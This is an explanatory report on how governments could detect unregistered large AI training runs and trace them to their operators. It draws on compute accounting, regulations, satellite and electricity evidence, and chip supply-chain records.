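# Attributing Unregistered Large AI Training Runs to Their Operators in Time to Act

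## What an unregistered training run is and who counts as its operator

A large AI training run is a computation in which thousands of specialised chips work together, usually for weeks or months, to produce one AI model. Some governments now require developers to notify them when a model passes a certain size, and researchers have drafted treaties that would forbid the largest runs. Somebody could break such a rule by training a model without telling anyone. A government that notices the run has to find out who is responsible, decide how sure it is, and act while it can still help. Speed matters because once a forbidden run has produced a model, people can copy it undetectably and use it on ordinary consumer hardware, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring AI chips.

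### How the size of a run is counted

A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes one. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, the chips feed it examples, measure the error in its output, work backwards to calculate how each parameter contributed to that error, and adjust every parameter slightly. They repeat this thousands or millions of times. Every step consists of simple arithmetic operations, each of which is one FLOP. The total number of FLOP measures the size of the run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the machines.

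The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate the total. For many language models it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A developer knows both figures and an outsider usually knows neither. The other formula works from the hardware:

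C = N × L × H × U.

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak the chips reach. In the Commission's example, a model's developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The hardware formula also shows why large runs need so many chips. With the Commission's H100 figures, one chip would need about 640 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in European law. Finishing in 90 days would take about 2,600 chips, and a run ten times larger would take about 26,000. These numbers are calculated from the formula, and real utilisation varies. The chips also need fast links to each other, because every update to the parameters combines work from all of them. Shavit observed that such runs therefore have a large physical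 and logistical footprint, so mostly sizable organisations undertake them. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100.

Which computation counts toward a model's total is partly a legal choice. The Commission counts all computation that adds to the model's capabilities, including that used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discarded. It excludes failed experiments and safety tests. The total can therefore include work done months apart and in different buildings, some of which an observer watching one building would miss. Developers are allowed a 30% error margin in their estimates, so a good-faith estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the European threshold, could describe a run just above it.

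The boundary between one run and the next can also be unclear. The Commission dates a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the first stage that builds general ability, and treats everything the same developer does to it afterwards as part of the same model. Anyone else who modifies the model normally becomes responsible for a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) follows a similar convention, counting the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 once because the developer made R1 by training V3 further.

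Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that in February 2025 xAI's Grok-3 became the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its median projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These extrapolations cover only notable models that their makers have announced, so they exclude unannounced runs.

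### What "unregistered" can mean today

A compute threshold is the number of FLOP, or of chips, above which a rule applies. An unregistered run is a training run above such a threshold that nobody declared to the body entitled to know about it. This definition depends on having such a rule and such a body, and few of either exist at present.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the text current to 27 July 2026, requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Developers allocate their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts and to notify based on that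 estimate. If a provider does not notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and may fine the provider.

This register is hard to use for identifying an unknown run because it records models. The notice must include, in particular, the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and an account of how the provider arrived at the estimate, but it doesn't have to include a street address. An official who has found a busy data centre therefore cannot simply look up whether the run inside it has been declared. Because of the two-week allowance, a missing notice also doesn't initially show that a run is unregistered, and a run may last anywhere from hours to months.

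The bigger gap concerns models that never reach the market. The Act's definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before market placement, and the Act defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. Zhang Ying, in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this leaves it unclear whether the duties reach a powerful model still in internal testing. The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap somewhat by treating internal use as market placement if the model is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. A notice can also fall due before training ends. But a laboratory that trains purely for its own research, with no plan to sell in Europe, has at least an arguable case that it has no obligations to the Commission.

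The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Zhang reports that a Commission vice-president publicly confirmed the requests on 29 August, which probably explains the discrepancy. The office sent these requests to companies it could already name, and it cannot send one to an operator it has not identified.

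The threshold may change. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite pressure from experts and member governments.

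President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned runs, and owners of very large computing clusters to report where those clusters were. This was the closest of any duty so far to a register of runs and sites. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no US federal duty has replaced it.

Some states have passed laws that focus on developers rather than individual training runs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Zhang notes that later retraining counts towards the total, but that the main disclosures are due at deployment. The law covers the period before release only indirectly, through assessments of the risks of internal use. She adds that a newer Illinois act lists development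 itself as one of its triggers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News (October 2026). That register will list companies, so a registered company could start a new run without adding an entry.

None of the surviving rules requires training runs themselves to be registered. Under most of them, a monitor cannot tell whether a run breaks the law until it knows whose run it is. The European duty depends on what the developer intends to do with the model, and the American state laws depend on which company is training and where it does business. Knowing how many chips ran for how many days is therefore not enough, and a monitor has to identify the operator before it can find a violation, or at least at the same time.

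### What a treaty would change

An outright ban would largely remove this difficulty, because size alone would make a run unlawful. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. Under this proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist today.

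They set their thresholds low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation every year. They note that DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, would both have been banned.

The proposal also sets a threshold in chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), in a comparison of treaty proposals, gives it as 16 H100s, and the monitoring regime applies to clusters of that size or larger. The hardware formula partly explains why the threshold is so low. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation reach 10²² FLOP in about 15 days and would need four years to reach 10²⁴. A smaller cluster could therefore hardly break the ban on its own in any useful time, though several together could.

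The prohibition thresholds in the same comparison range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and a lower threshold means more suspects. Scher and colleagues call verification practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive chips. That is true of frontier runs, but by the same arithmetic as before, a run just over their own ban threshold needs only about 260 H100s for 90 days. Far more organisations own or can rent 260 chips than 26,000.

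### Known sites and unknown sites

Undeclared runs can take place inside known AI data centres or outside them, and a monitor has different things to find out in each case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the policy institute RAND, treats the two separately. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing was what its owners claimed and that there was no undeclared computing. To confirm the second, they must account for all use of the known AI data centres and also check for hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

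At a known site, investigators know whose building it is but not what is being run inside or who is behind it. A cloud company may rent chips to hundreds of customers without knowing that one of them is training above the threshold. Looking at the building will not help much. Shavit points out that training a model for a beneficial purpose and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the company's own records or from instruments next to the chips.

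At an unknown site, nobody has linked the building to AI, so nobody involved has been identified. Secrecy is weak evidence of a guilty purpose, since companies also hide buildings from competitors and armed forces hide them routinely. A scattered run is even harder to attribute because it uses several buildings, which may have different landlords and may all serve a single organisation, so identifying one landlord reveals little.

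Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for several months. The 260-chip run that would break the Scher ban is below that scale, so their conclusions about what states could verify do not necessarily apply to it.

### Four layers of operator

The question of who is running a training run can have up to four correct answers. The facility operator runs the building and its power and cooling. The chip owner owns the processors. The user is the organisation whose model is being trained, and it may own neither the building nor the chips. The controller is the person, parent company or state that directs the user. A large technology company that trains its own model in its own data centre fills all four roles. In other cases, the roles are split between different parties.

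European law covers only part of this. In the Commission's examples, if company B develops a model for company A and company A markets it, company A is the provider. If a consortium has a model made, its coordinator is usually the provider. These examples point towards the user or the controller. The landlord and the chip owner have no duty to notify, although they can most easily see that something is running.

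There is little useful literature on mixed cases, so the assignments in this table are inferred from the definitions, without precedent to support them.

| Case | Facility operator | Chip owner | User | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant in a rented hall | The landlord | The tenant, or a firm leasing it the chips | The tenant, or a customer of the tenant | Whoever directs the user |
| Subsidiary renting chips abroad | A foreign data-centre company | A foreign cloud company | The subsidiary | The parent company |
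| Employee acting without permission | The employer or its landlord | The employer or its cloud supplier | The employee | Nobody above the employee, at first |
| Firm acting on a state's orders | The firm or a supplier | The firm or a supplier | The firm | The state |

In the case of the rented hall, investigators risk stopping at the landlord, whose name turns up first because it is on the building permit and probably on the electricity contract. The landlord may know nothing about the model but can switch off the power. The party best placed to stop a run is often not the one answerable for it, and a government that confuses the two will either punish a bystander or overlook the quickest remedy.

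The subsidiary spreads the evidence over at least two countries. The state where the chips are located can compel the cloud company to identify its customer, but it may get only the name of a small local firm with no history. Tracing that firm to its parent depends on company registers and courts in another country. Even full ownership doesn't show that the parent ordered the run, since it may have given its subsidiary a budget and left it alone.

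The layers fit worst when the user is an employee running the training on an employer's chips, because the definition is written for organisations. All the physical and financial traces lead to the employer, which did not direct the run and so is not its controller. The employer is still responsible in a weaker sense, because it left its chips unguarded. If it stops the run and hands over the logs once told, that supports the explanation that a rogue employee was behind it. If it lets the run continue, it has in effect adopted the run and become its controller.

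When a firm trains a model on a state's orders, the trail of chips and invoices can be complete and still lead only to the firm, because the order may have been given in conversation. State support does not by itself show control, since many governments provide cheap electricity and subsidies to companies whose models they do not direct. Treating the state as the controller requires evidence that it decided on the run or could call it off, and the government that could supply that evidence is the one under suspicion.

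### Detection and attribution

Detection means establishing that a run or facility exists, while attribution means establishing who is answerable for it. Detecting an unregistered run requires showing that a building holds AI chips, that they are training a model and not merely serving an existing one to customers, that the run's total compute will pass a threshold, and that nobody has declared it. A monitor can be certain of the first and guessing at the rest. Attribution then has to be done layer by layer. A finding can be solid for the chip owner but speculative for the controller, so each layer needs its own confidence grade.

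A monitor may identify the company that owns the chips before it finds the facility that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten remark that sales records and similar information can trace most chips to an owning company without necessarily locating the facility. A satellite image, by contrast, gives the facility's location but not the company's name.

Published work has concentrated on where training runs happen. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing for the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and asked how low the threshold can fall before each kind of enforcement stops working. They count the search for hidden capacity as successful when every facility above the threshold is known and monitored. They say their analysis ends at detecting a violation, and they leave to later research what response should follow, what would trigger it and who would run the system.

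For their purpose, that is a reasonable place to stop. If the site is in a cooperating state, its government could close the building first and identify the tenant afterwards. The omission matters more when the building is in a country that will not cooperate, or when the user has rented capacity in several places. Closing one hall stops only the chips there, and an unidentified user may still have a saved copy of the half-trained model and a contract for capacity elsewhere.

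## Finding the site from satellite images and electricity use

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, and a building full of them needs outdoor machinery to remove that heat. An analyst can measure this machinery in satellite images and use its size to make a rough estimate of the number of chips inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation does this for its public catalogue of AI data centres.

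### From an image to a number of chips

Epoch's analysts usually learn of a site from a news report, a company announcement, a database or a social media post before they look for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then zoomed in on the buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. This makes the site of an unregistered run harder to find, because the operator is unlikely to announce anything.

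Once they have a candidate building, the analysts look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, standing beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators are plainer boxes without fans, in rows along the walls. The substation, which takes in power from the grid, is usually a grey lot full of metal frames and cables, although in China and in hot countries it is often indoors. Epoch uses the combination to tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a large hall with only trucks and loading areas along its edges is probably a warehouse. The Federation says that recognising most of these features requires a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel, while Epoch prefers 30 centimetres or finer for counting fans.

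The cooling equipment provides the main measurement. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies. The next step is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, their network and their storage. The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch estimates the whole facility's peak demand by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

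At one building of Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), and the water flow stated in a permit document gives almost exactly the same figure. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site's page in the catalogue, lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building. Some of the towers may be spares or may cool machines other than AI chips, so an accurate fan count doesn't guarantee an accurate figure for computing capacity.

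Generators and substations provide a cross-check. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the power of each. Companies often size the generators to carry the full load, but Epoch warns that this is less and less true of the largest sites. Analysts can estimate a substation's capacity by comparing it with one whose capacity is known. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst inferred that another of similar size would also supply about 150 MW, which roughly matched the utility's later announcement. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch settled on 147 MW per building, based on six sources that gave figures between 139 and 190 MW.

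The last step turns megawatts into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads).

For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server, the network and the storage. A hall with 100 MW of IT power and chips rated at 1,000 watts would therefore hold about 57,000 of them. Multiplying that count by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the total in H100-equivalents.

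Photographs don't show what type of chip is inside, however. Epoch usually infers the type from who owns the chips and when the building opened, so somebody must already have identified the owner. A Google hall from early 2026 probably contains Google's own chips of a certain generation, and a Microsoft hall from mid-2025 probably contains Nvidia B200s. The type matters because newer chips do more with the same electricity. The three operating buildings in Omaha have the same IT power, but Epoch estimates that the first has the equivalent of 40,000 H100s and the third about 111,000. A monitor looking at an unidentified building would have nearly threefold uncertainty from the chips alone, enough to leave it unsure whether a run there would pass a given threshold.

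### Errors and coverage

According to the manufacturers' specifications, true cooling capacity can be up to twice as high or half as high as Epoch's model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. The model's estimates have been more accurate than that so far. They were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch obtained the real cooling capacity. Where Epoch had some other reference value, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so this isn't an independent test. In its notes, Epoch more cautiously expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, this means an 80% chance that the true value is between about 70 and 140 MW.

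Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. When Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but for now a large AI data centre can lack the most useful outward sign.

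In November 2025, Epoch's catalogue covered about 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* correctly reported. Epoch's estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, which is wide because the world total is uncertain. The rest is not necessarily secret, since Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. Its separate count of chip owners accounts for a larger share of the world's chips.

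Epoch AI now lists 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW, ranging from a little under 50 MW to more than 1,000 MW each. The catalogue is good evidence of what outsiders can learn about very large sites whose owners are mostly not hiding them, but much weaker evidence of what they could learn about a 5 MW hall or an owner who wants to stay unknown.

### How small a site can be and still stand out

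The best-known test on smaller sites is of a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to tell data centres from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed the only four below 10 MW in the sample, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range.

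Koopmanschap and Barten don't describe the classifier's design or say how many sites above 10 MW it was tested on, and the perfect score means little without that number. A classifier that detected ten sites out of ten could plausibly have a true miss rate of about one in four, and one that detected a hundred out of a hundred could plausibly have a rate of about 3%. They also give no false-alarm rate, which matters just as much in a search. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads for every million it scanned. By comparison, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

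A more recent attempt at automated screening uses public facility records instead of images. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trained a model on sites with public evidence of AI hardware or AI work, and treated all other sites as unknown, since a lack of disclosure doesn't prove that a site has no AI chips. The researchers tested the model on companies it had not seen. They present it as a way to find groups of sites where evidence of AI is more common than average, not as a reliable way to classify any single site.

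Koopmanschap and Barten worked out why small sites are hard to spot, mainly from equipment catalogues and American building surveys. The table gives their findings for the three smaller sizes. The top row extends their figures to a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the last column applies the hardware formula to a 90-day run on H100s at 50% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible outside | Ordinary sites that resemble it | FLOP in 90 days |
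|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | The largest cryptocurrency mines and heavy industry | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
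| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units | 3.8 × 10²³ |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is much smaller than one with 100,000, but it still has distinctive equipment. It fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, with cooling machinery normally found at much larger buildings. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a set of towers beside such a small building is an anomaly.

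That argument is weaker than it looks, because 3% of a million small buildings is 30,000 buildings. The size and arrangement of the AI site's towers should set it apart, since they differ from the small rooftop units on some commercial buildings. An analyst would have to measure the towers as well as spot them.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers, since they only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. It uses long horizontal chillers instead, like those on a hospital or a supermarket. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units and has no outward sign of its purpose. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but they also photograph only the outside, and a state can refuse them its airspace.

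As the last column of the table shows, a site at the edge of reliable detection could reach almost four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. In the same time, a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would probably go unnoticed, could reach almost four times the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for the ban that Scher and colleagues propose. Even 100 chips would reach that threshold in about eight months. Satellite images can therefore support a rule aimed at the very largest runs, but they can't enforce the stricter treaty proposals on their own.

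The gap is also likely to widen. A site's visibility depends on how much power it uses, and each new generation of chips does more computing per megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures assume about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch estimates roughly 1,400 for the third building in Omaha, and the projection for a fourth, due in 2028, implies about 3,800. At that density, a 10 MW site would hold about 38,000 H100-equivalents.

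All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if operators deliberately conceal their facilities, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues expect inspections and open-source searches to have difficulty finding sites that are underwater or otherwise hidden and well guarded. It is unknown how much concealment lowers the odds of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the question as under-investigated, and they base their own judgement on reasoning rather than a trial.

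The 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, which shows that detection is possible at that size but not that smaller sites are undetectable. Analysts might find smaller sites with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those published.

### Heat and electricity records

An ordinary satellite image can indicate a data centre's capacity but shows very little about how much of it is in use. Analysts can count the cooling fans but can't see how fast they turn, and cars in the car park show only that staff are present. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using thermal images to tell whether a data centre is in use. Because the chips and cooling run constantly, the building may stay within a narrow temperature range all day.

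Commercial thermal images are now sharp enough to try this. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas. According to the company, differences in heat across the chillers, transformers and electrical yards show which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. The company is describing its own product, and a single image can't show that a temperature remained steady. The site belongs to a bitcoin miner, and mining computers give off heat as AI chips do, so thermal images may show that a site is running but not what it is running. Scher and Thiergart themselves think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

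Electricity records can also reveal a running site, whatever it looks like. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night, whereas a data centre's demand is high and nearly flat around the clock. A utility could search its customer records for that pattern, but again, many innocent customers would match. At 10 MW, these include smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals, university campuses and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW on average. At 1 MW, cold-storage warehouses, hotels and telephone exchanges also match, and at 0.1 MW there are millions of matches in the United States alone.

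A flat load also doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or serving one to customers. Much more frequent measurements inside the building might help tell the two apart, but monthly or hourly billing records will not.

Images and electricity records are most useful together, because their errors have different causes. A data centre in an old factory may look ordinary from above but use far more power than a business of its apparent kind. If one screening method flags 1% of ordinary buildings by appearance, another flags 1% by electricity use, and the errors are unrelated, both methods will flag only one ordinary building in 10,000. In practice the errors are partly related, since a chemical plant has both large cooling equipment and steady electricity use. Combining the methods still reduces the number of places that inspectors would have to visit. Baker and colleagues consider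 images especially useful when inspections of suspect sites can follow.

Any government can buy satellite images of another country, but only the local utility, or a state with power over it, can read a site's electricity meter. A site with its own power plant doesn't appear in the utility's records as a large customer, but the plant itself can be visible from above. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, where, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the company's permits allowed 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Generators for a 1 MW site would attract much less attention than that enormous plant.

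### From the building to a name

Satellite images contain very little that identifies anyone. The best clue is the design of the buildings, because large companies tend to reuse designs. Epoch confirmed that the buildings in Madison County were Amazon's by comparing them with an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana. This works for a company with several known sites, but the operator of a single unregistered site may have no earlier building to compare. A matching design also only suggests who built the site, and the builder may have rented it to someone else.

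Permit and utility records are more informative. Permit applications often state the address and the facility owner. Utilities sometimes name their customers in public. In May 2025, for example, the Memphis utility announced that xAI had requested a further 150 MW. A government investigating a site on its own territory can probably get an initial name fastest by requesting the permit and the electricity account, though if the hall is rented, the name may be only the landlord's.

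Investigators can also use images to check what a named company says about its site. In April 2025, the data-centre company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier showed that parts of the foundations were still missing. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but finds that the claim, as usually understood, is inconsistent with the images. An investigator could use the same method to check an operator's claim that a hall is empty or unfinished.

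Identifying the user is harder. Epoch writes that even a perfect analysis of a data centre sometimes doesn't show who uses the site or how much of it they use. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. Sharper images would not help, because that information is in a contract. Images help even less with identifying the controller, who may never have been near the building.

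Epoch AI's catalogue marks the names of chip owners as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". The owner field refers only to the AI hardware, and Epoch warns that the same company doesn't necessarily own or operate the facility. The field is blank for ten of the 96 sites. The Omaha page lists Google as the chip owner, without qualification, but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". DeepMind is an obvious guess because it is Google's AI laboratory, but Google also rents computing power to other companies.

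This is graded attribution on a small scale. Doubt about the user doesn't weaken the finding about the owner, and a field can stay empty when there is no good candidate. However, the labels don't give probabilities. They also serve a catalogue, where a wrong guess only requires a correction. A government that cut off a company's computing power because of a "speculative" label could seriously harm a bystander.

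Investigators also have to avoid circular reasoning. Epoch's figures for who owns which chips come partly from its analysis of data centres, which itself uses chip ownership figures, so in that analysis Epoch relies only on ownership figures from other sources. An investigator under time pressure could easily guess the owner of a data hall, use the guess to estimate the chips inside, and then treat a plausible chip count as confirmation of the owner.

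When a site's owner is known with confidence but its user is speculative, as in Omaha, the next step is to ask the owner. Google, the owner in Omaha, knows who uses its chips, and a government with authority over Google could require it to answer without needing more images.

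## Tracing chips, money and cloud customers to an operator

A cloud company can usually name the user of its chips because it bills that user. Chipmakers, server builders, sellers and shippers keep earlier records of the chips. An investigator can also follow chips forward from the factory, which may lead to a building that nobody had noticed.

### From the factory to the tenant

The supply chain for advanced AI chips starts with very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory, and only three firms produce that memory. More companies handle the chips later. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which can be a server manufacturer rather than the company that will run the chips. Weeks or months can then pass before anyone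 switches the server on.

The table follows a typical Nvidia chip. It combines these accounts with inferences about what ordinary business records contain.

| Step | Who holds the record | Name in the record | What the record may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | The chip's designer, Nvidia | The buyer |
| First sale | Nvidia | A server manufacturer or distributor | The company that will run the chip |
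| Sale of the server | The manufacturer or distributor | The buyer on the invoice | Whether the buyer is a middleman |
| Border crossing | Customs offices in both countries | The exporter and importer | Any resale after arrival |
| Installation | The data-centre company | The tenant of the hall | The tenant's own customers |
| Rental | The cloud company | The account holder | Whoever stands behind the account |

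Computing power can be rented out more than once. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents some from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers. An investigator who asked the smaller company to identify its customer would be told it was Microsoft, and would then have to ask Microsoft who its customer was, perhaps under another country's law.

Customs records are the easiest of these to study from outside, because governments publish the totals. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate from such data that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The totals are broken down by country, not company, but comparing the exporting and importing countries' figures can reveal where records are false. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion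 of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Gaps can also have innocent causes, such as different rules for goods in transit, so a gap is a reason to check the individual customs declarations, which name an importer.

Most treaty proposals would replace this patchwork with deliberate tracking. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six call for tracking chip production and seven for a register of chip locations. In the version they describe, inspectors follow every new chip through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored building, and nobody may transfer chips elsewhere without special permission. They think this could work for new chips because so few factories are involved that governments could stop production if tracking failed, but they did not study the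 legal and commercial obstacles. The register would have to rely on owners to declare chips already sold, and somebody planning a secret run would have a reason not to declare theirs.

### Counting chips by owner

Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips. Named companies own 15.7 million of these (78%), Chinese customers, whom the data treat as a single group, own 1.12 million, and other owners hold 3.36 million. The "chips" are probably H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s and calls this roughly a quarter of the world total.

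Epoch AI estimated who owns the 15.7 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten say it "traced", but it did not follow individual chips. It started from Nvidia's statements to investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch took financial analysts' estimates of each customer's share, checked them against the companies' capital spending, adjusted some of them, and divided up the chips accordingly. By its estimate, Microsoft provided about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 and Meta about 13%. Epoch assigned all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it had no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. The method is reasonable for ranking the largest owners, but it can't show where a particular server went. A government would need the sales records of Nvidia and the server manufacturers to find that out.

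Most of the 3.36 million chips with "other" owners belong to familiar kinds of organisation. Epoch thinks the most important group is probably the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest of these, CoreWeave, had 850 MW of active data-centre capacity, and there are dozens more. The rest of the chips belong to companies that buy their own, research laboratories, and government-supported projects owned mostly by companies.

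Koopmanschap and Barten use these figures to estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster. A cluster whose owner is unknown can only contain chips whose owner is unknown. They expect that further work could trace all but roughly a million of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would limit any such cluster to about that number.

A million H100s at 50% utilisation would pass 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest prohibition threshold in any of the eight proposals, in a little over three weeks. The limit therefore rules out little beyond a secret rival to the very largest AI companies. It is also imprecise. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated both the "other" category and the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, which is as much as the entire unaccounted-for remainder. It is unclear whether the 20.2 million figure predates the correction.

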